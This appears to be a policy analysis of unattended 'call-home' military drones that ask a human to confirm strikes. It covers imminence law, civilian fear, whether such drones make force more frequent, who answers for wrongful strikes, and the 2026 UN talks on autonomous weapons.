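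Here "imminent" keeps most of its ordinary meaning, and the drone's message contains almost no evidence that an attack is imminent. Ministers would have to decide, and the launcher could be many kilometres away before they answered. To avoid the delay, a government might decide in advance that any launcher outside its base counts as an imminent attack. Officials would then have made the decision to allow a strike before the drone took off, and the person the drone calls would only be checking that the object was a launcher.

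The case of the Ecuadorian fishing boat shows how much a picture can leave out, although it happened at sea and the court has yet to test the fishermen's account. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband, which someone looking at a picture of the boat could not have known without hearing from the navy.

### A weapon that waits for one person

A drone or hidden gun could wait beside a road for months until one particular man passed. Israel's killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist in 2020 came close to this, though published accounts do not describe a weapon waiting for months without an operator. One argument for such a weapon is that it targets an individual instead of a type of vehicle, and the person confirming the strike could wait for a day when the target was alone.

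Under the American rules of 2013 and 2022, officials approved a target by name, and the approval lasted until the next annual review, so a hidden weapon could have waited most of a year on one decision. But officials also had to judge, at the time of the strike, whether capture was feasible and whether non-combatants were in danger. They could not make those judgments in advance, when they hid the weapon.

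A threat is hard to call imminent if the plan allows six months for the man to appear. Defenders can answer that the threat continues and that the moment he drives past may be the last chance to stop him. That argument may satisfy the American phrase "continuing, imminent threat", but it does not satisfy human rights law, under which his plans would have to endanger someone's life that day. The authorities could also use the six months to try to arrest him, which makes it harder to call the killing a last resort.

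Recognising the man is a further problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the camera sees 200 faces a day for 180 days, 36,000 in all, and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000. It would make about 3.6 false calls. If the target passes once and the software recognises him, about one call in 4.6, or 22 percent, would be right. With one false match in a million faces, about 97 percent of calls would be right. If the intelligence was wrong and he never uses that road, every call would be false, however good the software.

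The person who confirms the strike would therefore need independent evidence that the man was there that day, such as a report from someone who saw him leave home. Six months after the weapon was put in place, the person on duty may never have heard of him, and would also need to know whether he still belonged to the group, whether police could arrest him, who was in the car with him and whether the approval was still valid.

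### Life under drones

The best-known research on people who live under drones is a study that the law schools of Stanford and New York University published in September 2012. The researchers made two trips to Pakistan, carried out more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts, and reviewed thousands of pages of documents and press reports. They concluded that drones over northwest Pakistan caused what the ACLU's *NYU–Stanford Report Documents U.S. Government's False Narrative on Drone Strikes* calls "daily, incessant emotional and psychological terror". Some people avoided gatherings or kept their children home from school. Repeated strikes on the same place made others afraid to help the wounded.

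Critics objected that this was not a random sample. A Pakistani legal charity that represented victims of drone strikes helped find many of the interviewees, and the researchers met them in cities because the tribal areas were too dangerous. People in the tribal areas were also living with militants and Pakistani army operations, so interviews could not easily separate the fear of drones from other fears. Farhat Taj, a Pakistani scholar, had argued in 2010 that many residents of Waziristan welcomed the strikes because they feared the Taliban more. Neither side had a representative survey. The interviews are good evidence that some people lived in constant fear and of how they responded to it, but not of how many people lived this way.

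Reporting from Somalia suggests that the fear depends on what drones have done nearby. Omar Abdullahi's relatives had not been afraid of drones until one killed him. Three months later, his mother told Drop Site News that drones still flew near the town and that she prayed for them to fall from the sky. A reporter gathered this account from one bereaved family soon after the death.

The people in these accounts could often see or hear the aircraft. A drone waiting on the ground is silent, so Somali herders or Pakistani villagers would be as unsure which roads were safe as civilian drivers near the front in Ukraine. They might be calmer if they did not know about the drones, but after the first strike they would have reason to fear any road.

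## Whether unattended drones make force more frequent

How many people would live with that fear depends partly on how often armed forces used such drones. Critics have long argued that leaders choose force more easily when it puts none of their own soldiers at risk. For call-home drones, the argument runs like this:

1. Armed forces had too few drone crews, so they had to ration strikes.
2. Drones that search unattended remove that limit.
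3. Nothing else restrains strikes as tightly.
4. Strikes will therefore become more frequent and spread to more places.

Writers often call this the threshold argument, because they expect the weapon to lower the threshold for using force. The argument matters even if each strike becomes more careful. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that a rise in the number of conflicts can outweigh a fall in the casualties of each. The same is true of strikes. If an army halves the number of bystanders it kills per strike but carries out three times as many strikes, it kills 50 percent more bystanders.

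### Crews and strikes since 2007

Drone strikes in Pakistan fell between 2010 and 2012 while the Air Force was adding patrols, which suggests that a shortage of crews had not been holding strikes down. The Air Force went from 33 patrols in 2008 to 65 in May 2014, according to Kelsey's *RPA community launches 65th combat air patrol* (2014). Strikes in Pakistan rose from five in 2007 to 122 in 2010, then fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, according to Johnston and Sarbahi's *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016).

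Some drones may have moved to Yemen. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) reports that American strikes there rose from about one a month in 2011 to more than one a week in 2012. But al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had also captured territory, and strikes peaked while the government was fighting to win it back. The comparison is rough because the patrol figures cover the whole world and the CIA ran the campaign in Pakistan.

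American strikes in Somalia rose twelvefold in 2025, although the Air Force was no longer short of drone crews and its Reaper fleet was shrinking. That year's total was more than twice the 48 strikes that Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts for the four years of the Biden administration. A change of policy in Washington explains the increase much better than the supply of crews does. Some of the strikes needed no drone crews, since Navy aircraft took part, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Doubled Its Airstrikes in Somalia, Surpassing 2024 Levels* (2025).

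The war with Iran then took about a fifth of the Air Force's Reaper patrols during its heaviest fighting, but strikes in Somalia continued at nine or ten a month, close to the 2025 rate. The number of strikes may depend more on the ground war than on how many patrols are available. The strike of 29 November 2026, for example, hit an area where Somali government troops were fighting al-Shabaab, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

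The evidence that scarcity delayed individual strikes is better. Johnston and Sarbahi explain that the number of drones over Pakistan's tribal areas varied with demand in other regions. Some were unarmed, so their crews had to ask another aircraft to attack, and the target could escape in the meantime. The premise about rationing is therefore plausible for large wars, where commanders wanted more patrols than the Air Force could fly, but weak for the smaller campaigns in Pakistan and Somalia.

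### What more searching would add

The number of strikes a force carries out is roughly its search hours multiplied by the targets it finds per hour and the share of those it decides to attack. Unattended drones would increase the search hours, although people would still have to launch and repair the aircraft. The other two numbers might change, because a force sends its first patrols where it expects the most targets.

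In the worked example with 100 drones, a person approved about 17 right strikes and 10 wrong ones a day. Suppose the force adds 900 drones over roads with as much traffic per drone but only a tenth as many targets, and enough people to answer their calls. Right strikes would rise to about 32 a day. Wrong strikes would rise to about 100, because they depend on how much ordinary traffic the drones examine. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how strikes could become much more frequent without the force finding many more targets, and how most of the extra strikes could be mistakes.

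### The limits that would remain

The weakest of the three premises, at least for the past, is that nothing else restrains strikes as tightly. Other limits held strikes in Somalia to ten in 2024. The table shows how quickly each limit can change and whether unattended search would loosen it. The last column is inference, since no public record covers a complete drone system that patrols unattended and calls a human to confirm targets.

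| Limit | How quickly it can change | Would unattended search loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | Years, to recruit and train people | Yes, for watching, but less for launch and repair |
| Intelligence on whom to strike | Months or years | Yes for types of vehicle, hardly at all for named people |
| Munitions | Months or years, to expand production | No, since an expendable drone is used up in each strike |
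| Air defences | Days in a war, years in peacetime | Only if the drones are cheap enough to lose |
| Host-state consent | A day | In part, if the drone needs no local airfield |
| Domestic politics | Weeks to years | Little, since a Reaper already risks no pilot |
| Approval rules | A day | No, but a government could rewrite them to suit the drones |

Johnston and Sarbahi note that strikes on particular people in Pakistan reportedly relied on networks of informants. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, names identifying the enemy without harming civilians as one of the main problems in fighting insurgents. Software that recognises vehicles does little to identify particular people or to tell insurgents from civilians. But an army could still carry out more strikes, without knowing more about the group it was fighting, by attacking more lorries and fuel stores and fewer named commanders.

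The supply of munitions would limit a large war but not a small campaign. Ukraine used 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, about 80 times as many as the United States would have needed for its 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025 if each strike had used one drone.

**Air defences.** In 2013 General Mike Hostage, who ran the Air Force's combat forces, called the Predator and Reaper "useless" against an enemy with strong defences, because it would quickly shoot them down (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *End of 65 Caps*). Heavy Reaper losses in the war with Iran confirmed the danger, but commanders kept using the aircraft, which shows that it was not useless. They would be very unlikely to accept the same losses with pilots on board. Air defences therefore restrain a force less when it can accept losing its aircraft, and cheap unattended drones would weaken that restraint more than the Reaper did.

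Host governments have practical as well as legal control over crewed drones, because a Reaper needs an airfield within reach and some government has to provide it. A drone that can be launched from a ship or a lorry would weaken that practical control. States would still legally need consent, but a state that broke the law would need less help from others.

Approval rules and domestic politics have had the most influence on the number of strikes outside war zones, and a president can change the rules in a day. This suggests a stronger version of the threshold argument. The number of available crews may not have determined how often the United States used force in ordinary years, but it limited how much force the country could use once it had dropped its other restraints. In 2025 the United States could expand its campaign in Somalia with the drones and crews it had, but it would have struggled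 to do the same in ten countries at once. Unattended drones would raise that limit, though a government might rarely come close to it.

### When no pilot is at risk

Research on whether leaders use force more readily with drones has mostly studied remotely piloted aircraft. Lin-Greenberg, who ran the wargames about lost drones, reviews earlier work which found that American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke, who ran survey experiments on Americans, describe the effect on support for force as "important but nuanced".

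Results about autonomous weapons need more caution. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that most experiments on them used American respondents and that many described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the effect of unmanned weapons on leaders' readiness to use lethal force as still unclear.

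The wargames concerned what happens after an aircraft is lost. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

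None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the probability that those three would be exactly the crewed-aircraft teams was 1 in 35. The recorded discussions fit the result. Players on the drone teams joked about the lost Predator, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The crewed-aircraft teams talked about the dead crew and did not mention what the aircraft cost.

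Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. They preferred milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

Real crises offer some support. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not respond publicly. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

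All the players were American and the game was short and fictional, so it shows that restraint is plausible, but not how common it is. In another wargame, however, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation.

In his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to grow into a wider war. In a talk summarised in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he called the greater willingness to use force a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they bear fewer of the consequences. The number of serious wars could rise or fall, depending on the size of each effect. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each would escalate, there would be 50 percent more escalations. The wargames do not measure how many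 confrontations drones add, so they cannot show whether serious wars would become more common.

Drones can make a threat convincing because a state can afford to keep using them for a long time. A traditional theory holds that a threat is more convincing if carrying it out would be costly. However, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, by the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart, reports a survey of 259 foreign military officers that found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. A convincing threat might make an attack unnecessary, but the low cost of drones could also prolong a campaign that a state would otherwise have abandoned.

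The finding about lost aircraft should carry over to call-home drones, since neither they nor Predators have anyone on board. The decision to use force might change more. A leader who approves a month of unattended patrols allows strikes without choosing any of them, and may find that easier than sending a remotely piloted drone to attack a known target. This is inference, because Lin-Greenberg's experiments did not give players that choice.

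### Whether strikes reduce attacks

How often drones strike also depends on what the strikes achieve. A campaign that permanently weakened an armed group could end, whereas one that suppressed it for a week would have to continue.

Johnston and Sarbahi compared drone strikes and militant attacks on civilians in Pakistan's seven tribal agencies, week by week, from January 2007 to September 2011. They controlled for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected all of them in the same week. On average an agency had 0.88 attacks a week, but 0.68 in a week with a drone strike. Attacks also killed and injured fewer people in those weeks, and they found no conclusive evidence that violence moved to places within 150 kilometres.

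To treat this as cause and effect, the researchers had to assume that the exact week of a strike was close to random. They gave several reasons for this assumption, including clouds, the work schedules of officials who approved strikes and the scarcity of drones, but still urged caution about causes.

Their results did not firmly show that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike. They suggest that drones may need to keep up continual pressure to be effective. To get the benefit every week in all seven agencies, the United States would have needed at least 364 strikes a year, three times the number in 2010. Limits on crews and the rules for approving strikes made that unlikely at the time. A commander with unattended drones could come closer to that number, so even evidence in favour of strikes is a reason to expect more of them.

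In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) linked the American drone programme in Pakistan to 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month. They found that damage from strikes could not explain the whole drop, and that fear of being targeted had also made insurgents move, communicate and trust each other less.

Other researchers found that strikes made some violence worse:

- Rigterink studied 379 strikes, 137 of them aimed at a particular leader, and treated whether a strike hit or missed him as a matter of chance, according to Political Science Now. Groups carried out between 48 and 70 percent more attacks after a hit than after a miss in three of the following six months, apparently because new leaders struggled to control their fighters.
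- Gartzke and Walsh, in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes which killed militants led to more attacks on civilians in cities, where the militants had moved to escape the drones. Johnston and Sarbahi could have missed this, because Pakistan's largest cities are more than 150 kilometres from the tribal areas.

Aqil Shah interviewed people in Pakistan and found that strikes had no significant effect on militant recruitment, according to a review by Butt (2019). The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A strike could reduce attacks nearby, increase them in a distant city and leave recruitment unchanged. Nearly all of these studies are about one country before 2016, and none involved drones that searched unattended.

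The strikes also did harm that casualty figures don't measure. Bertolotti and colleagues used records of 12 billion calls and texts from about six million phone users to track people's movements around the time of 74 American strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012. People who had used their phones within 15 miles of a strike travelled 24 percent farther than usual that day. About 4,500 of them, or 5 percent, left the area for at least a day, and roughly a quarter of those stayed away for more than a month. These effects appeared even when a strike killed no civilians, but they were larger when it did.

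The same researchers write in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* that five other large attacks and explosions in Yemen displaced only 1.7 percent of people nearby. They think the best explanation for the difference is fear of an unseen weapon that could return without warning. If so, the fear that Mir and Moore credit with holding back insurgents also drove civilians from their homes. More frequent strikes would presumably displace more people, even if every one hit a lawful target.

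### The case for restraint

Supporters of drones can answer that long observation makes force more selective. A drone that can stay for several days lets the person in charge wait until the target has left a crowded street, while a crew that has to leave in an hour has a reason to attack while it can. Long observation can also reduce insurgent attacks without killing anyone, if Mir and Moore are right that insurgents changed their behaviour mainly because they feared the drones.

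An article in War on the Rocks, based on interviews with people from Pakistan's tribal areas, supports the claim about selectivity. Interviewees who favoured the strikes had opposed them in the early years but changed their minds between 2009 and 2011, as targeting became more accurate. The interviews do not show that most residents agreed. The improvement also came partly from hiring more analysts and linguists, and unattended search is meant to reduce that kind of work. An unattended drone could watch for just as long, but the person it calls to confirm a target would not have learned what a crew learns from watching.

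Operators of expendable drones may also have less freedom to wait than it appears. A Reaper crew that holds its fire can bring the aircraft home, but an expendable drone that attacks nothing may be lost anyway when its battery runs down. An operator who sees a possible target in the drone's last hour could be tempted to approve the strike to avoid wasting the drone.

The most ambitious claim is that drones can replace invasions. American special forces carried out hundreds of raids in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had troops on the ground. It had fewer options in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Johnston and Sarbahi conclude that drones partly make up for a government's lack of physical presence in such places. Drones probably saved many lives if the alternative to 100 strikes was a ground war, but they added to the use of force if the alternative was to leave an armed group to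 local police and soldiers. Researchers cannot tell from the number of strikes which alternative a government would have chosen, and the answer may differ between countries.

A force could keep most of the benefits of the long, patient observation that supporters value by using unattended drones only to find possible targets. A crew would then watch each possible target for hours before anyone approved a strike, so the number of strikes would again depend on the number of crews.

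## Who answers for a strike, and what the rules require

Some strikes by call-home drones will kill the wrong people, and someone will have to work out who was at fault. That is harder when the people involved made their decisions days apart and in different organisations.

Suppose that, during a war, a drone has waited beside a road for two days. Its software labels a lorry with a folded crane as a missile launcher and sends one still picture to the person on duty. That person, who has two other calls waiting, looks at the picture for 40 seconds and approves the strike. The lorry belongs to an electricity company, and the strike kills the three repair workers inside.

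### What each person knew

The person who confirmed the target saw a label, a position and a picture. They did not know that the company was repairing a power line nearby, and perhaps nobody had told them that the software often mistakes crane lorries for launchers. They could have refused or asked for a second picture. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this is also customary law, so it binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States. But what was feasible depended on how many calls were waiting, which the person at the desk could not control.

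The commander had more control. The commander chose the road, the two-day limit, the kind of vehicle and the number of drones per operator, and could have asked the electricity company where its crews were working.

Sari thinks the commander could not say that the checking was finished before launch. In Sari's analysis, the duty to verify has four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is legally a target, and singling out the particular object. Nobody can complete the last part until there is a particular object, so the duty continues after launch. The Red Cross, as Sari reads it, suggests that the operator must finish verifying before activating an autonomous weapon. The same disagreement affects the judgment of whether likely civilian harm is excessive, because that judgment has to follow verification.

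Sari's account suits a call-home drone, since the operator who answers its call can finish what the commander began. It also shows how each can leave the checking to the other. The commander may expect the operator to catch any civilian lorry, while the operator assumes the commander would not have picked a road that civilian lorries use.

The developer chose the pictures the software learned from and the score at which it calls a human. If tests had shown that crane lorries caused half the false alarms, the company could have warned the army or raised that score. It would have a legal reason to give the warning. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court ruling, contractors can defend themselves against many claims over faulty designs if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about.

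A senior official may never have approved the drone, because the American directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode from review by three senior officials. Someone in the Pentagon would still have accepted the test results, since the Department of Defense requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this year's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two thirds.

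### The responsibility gap

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for a death caused by an autonomous machine. In the best-known version for weapons, from 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a death only if they could have foreseen and controlled what caused it. The makers and commander of a fully autonomous weapon, he said, cannot foresee or control which targets it will choose, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death.

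Requiring a person to approve every strike by a call-home drone may only determine who gets blamed, even though it seems to close the gap in accountability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that after accidents with automated systems, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She calls that operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

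Critics reply to Sparrow that a commander who releases a weapon without knowing how it will behave can be held responsible for that choice, as for any reckless order. The political scientist Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that armies already spread responsibility across a hierarchy, because officers and politicians set the conditions in which soldiers act, and that they could do the same for the actions of autonomous weapons.

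Probably nobody would face criminal punishment for the strike on the lorry. A war crime generally requires intent or, in some legal systems, recklessness. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that the attack was unintentional. The military punished nobody for its 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

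Commanders are also liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing. This doctrine is hard to apply to a machine's mistake because software cannot commit a crime. Tan finds it unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation would be responsible if the drones' later hunt for its scattered tanks violated the law.

The state is easier to hold responsible. Under Protocol I, a country answers for everything members of its armed forces do and may owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty. But the families of the repair workers could rarely sue a foreign state themselves and would depend on their own government to press the claim.

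Sparrow's argument therefore applies better to a drone that strikes without calling than to one that calls. For the lorry, the more likely problem is that several people each made a defensible mistake too small to punish. Accounts of the Minab school strike suggest something similar, citing outdated data, a missing review and staff who expected the software to warn them.

### What an inquiry would need

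An inquiry could sort these mistakes out only if the army had kept the right records.

| Record | What it would show about the lorry |
|---|---|
| The call exactly as it appeared on the operator's screen | Whether a careful person could have seen the mistake |
| The drone's other pictures | Whether a better one was available |
| The answer, and who gave it | Whether another operator had already refused |
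| Times of the picture, the call, the answer and the impact | How long the call waited and how long anyone looked at it |
| The other calls waiting | Whether the unit had enough staff |
| Software version, settings, permitted area and hours | Whether an update caused the error and whether the drone kept to its limits |
| Earlier calls about crane lorries, including refused ones | Whether the unit already knew about the problem |

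An expendable drone destroys its memory when it hits, so the army would have to save these records at the receiving end. In the worked example with 100 drones, saving a one-megabyte clip from each of the 218 daily calls would take about 80 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card.

A single drone sending continuous video at one megabit a second would produce about 11 gigabytes a day. It would have to transmit all day, which could reveal its position. The inquiry would normally see only what the drone reported, not what it ignored.

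The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make some of this compulsory. According to Liang, it would require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A false alarm that a person rejected might count as a near miss, in which case other units could learn from the repository that the system can mistake crane lorries for targets. The bill's prospects are uncertain, and the House version leaves much more to the Pentagon.

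Records also protect the operator, because they could show that the unit allowed 40 seconds to decide. But the records help outsiders only if somebody releases them, and AFRICOM already declines to identify the aircraft behind its strikes.

### Fewer people who can refuse

American troops must obey lawful orders, but a clearly unlawful order does not excuse what they do. This rule is a weak safeguard against a mistake like the lorry, which nobody recognised as a mistake. It matters more when a leader wants a strike that the people carrying it out can see is wrong.

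Suppose ten of the people working on a Reaper strike know enough to object to it, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one objects is about 40 percent. With two people it is about 10 percent, and with one it is 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is based on people deciding independently. People often don't, since an analyst may stay silent because everyone else has.

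Larger teams also contain more people who might report a strike. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked documents about the drone campaigns and received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021. An operator who sees one clip from each of 70 places in a shift would know much less about any of them than a member of a larger team would.

Requiring one person to approve a strike is arguably a better safeguard than spreading the decision across a team. Many people watched the car in Kabul for hours, and the strike still went ahead. A single person who has to approve a strike may feel more responsible than one of ten, and can stop it without anyone's agreement. That power would mean little if a commander could pass a refused call to other operators until one approved it, so the records should include refusals.

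The choice of what the drone looks for is a larger concern. A commander who wanted to kill any man carrying a rifle once needed many crews to go along. With call-home drones, a few people could change the target settings, and operators would see only the calls that resulted. Even one person could make that change and still comply with the draft text for the UN talks in Geneva, which allowed only a human to change a weapon's target and mission settings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

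### What American rules require

Killing the repair workers would not clearly break American policy on autonomy. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Tan notes has no formal or agreed definition. The necessary level depends on the weapon, the setting and the time available. A lawyer could argue that 40 seconds was too short, but could not cite a minimum time. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

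The directive's limits on time and area are relative too, because they depend on what the commander and operator intended, so a commander who intends a month-long patrol over a whole province has set a limit, though a very loose one. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful human control, the stronger standard that campaigners have long wanted.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, points towards more autonomy. It covers how all the services choose what to attack, and it is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says that AI will start actions while people monitor it, and that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for ethical guidelines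 but does not provide them.

The doctrine on responsibility is traditional. Commanders are responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. A commander could therefore be responsible for an exchange that software began and an operator in another unit completed.

Accountability is one of four principles in President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026. According to the summary in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), this principle covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but not who answers for a strike. The updated directive that the memorandum ordered does not appear to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the best guide to American rules.

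Congress may put some of those rules into law. Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill would keep the directive's phrase about human judgment and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. A bill text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) would also require a senior technology official to check, before development, that a weapon can stay within its commander's intended time and area, but none of these provisions would limit how long a patrol can last.

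Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could divide responsibility further. Each service would set up its own part, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Vincent reports that the leaders of an effort called Project Agincourt issued the guidance and deadlines for organising the command. The separate robotics command in the Senate bill would train forces and write doctrine, but use its systems through the existing regional commands. If Hegseth's command worked the same way, one organisation would train the person who answers the drone's call and another would choose the road the drone patrols. The public plans do not specify which commander would answer for a mistake involving both organisations.

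### What states agreed in September

The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted its "elements of an instrument" on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, In den Bosch, summarised them at the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. They characterise the weapons, state that humanitarian law applies, require control and human judgment, list ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and cover responsibility and accountability. They are not binding, and Türkiye put on record its understanding that they create no new legal obligations.

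Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version leaves out ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have been the natural basis for requiring the records an inquiry needs.

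Another change narrowed the text's scope from international law in general to humanitarian law, so it barely covers a patrol over a country at peace, where human rights law would govern a killing.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the draft as a basis for a treaty but asked for two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because software could not reliably recognise fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and because police or criminals might use such weapons outside war. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it briefly carries soldiers, but may be carrying only civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

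The second rule would greatly affect wars like the current one in Ukraine. A missile launcher is military by nature, but a commercial lorry carrying ammunition is a target only because of how an army is using it. A force could still attack that lorry with a weapon that a person controls.

### The November conference

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. The conference works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

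Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate from the draft. By early September it counted 70 of the 128. Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules at the conference, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

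Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

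States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, which extends the work to 2028. According to Anews, the expert group may recommend that the result become a binding protocol. Any state could block that too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted. In his account of the last night, Russia resisted the wording more visibly than the United States, but both countries had also worked to weaken the September report.

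Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that humans should control them but wants each state to choose how. It also sees benefits in the weapons and opposes moving the talks to another forum.

The United States has long relied on principles that it helped the expert group adopt in 2019. One is that humans cannot delegate responsibility for obeying the law to machines, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States has become warier of international rules on military AI in general. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the country voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject after supporting a similar one in 2024, and warned of a "global governance regime".

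Treaty supporters wanted a deadline. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another discussion-only mandate would solve nothing. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

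Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold suggests. States did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks inside the convention had produced too little. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other states from buying them, but it would not bind the two countries that resisted most in Geneva.

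### Limits that may not reach the drone

Even a strict treaty based on the September text might do little about call-home drones, because its definition seems to leave out a drone that cannot fire without a human's answer. According to a United Nations transcript, shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded that states had understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. They had also understood it to include a weapon if people choose only a category of target and the system decides which objects belong to it.

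The rules would therefore cover a drone with a setting for striking when its link fails, even if the unit never used that setting. One benefit would be that a manufacturer wanting to avoid them would have to design the drone to require human confirmation for every strike.

But a drone that always asked a human to confirm its targets would also avoid limits that suit it unusually well, even if it searched for a month. The draft text that Human Rights Watch described in September called for limits on a weapon's scale, target types, time, area and number of attacks. The Group of Governmental Experts had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

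| Proposed limit | What it guards against | How a long unattended patrol strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Outdated information about a place | One decision by a commander covers 200 objects in a day, as in the worked example, but 6,000 in a month |
| Area | Attacks in places the commander has not studied | A flying drone could search a whole district |
| Target type | Confusion with civilian objects | A commander may add types so that a long wait is not wasted |
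| Number of attacks | Errors that build up | An expendable drone attacks once, so the limit matters only if it covers the whole fleet |

Lawmakers could write a wider definition. A U.S. Senate bill covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention or communication. Because of the word "or", a drone that identifies a launcher by itself would seem to count, even if a person approves the strike. The definition could also cover many ordinary weapons whose sensors pick out targets for a crew, and governments would resist that.

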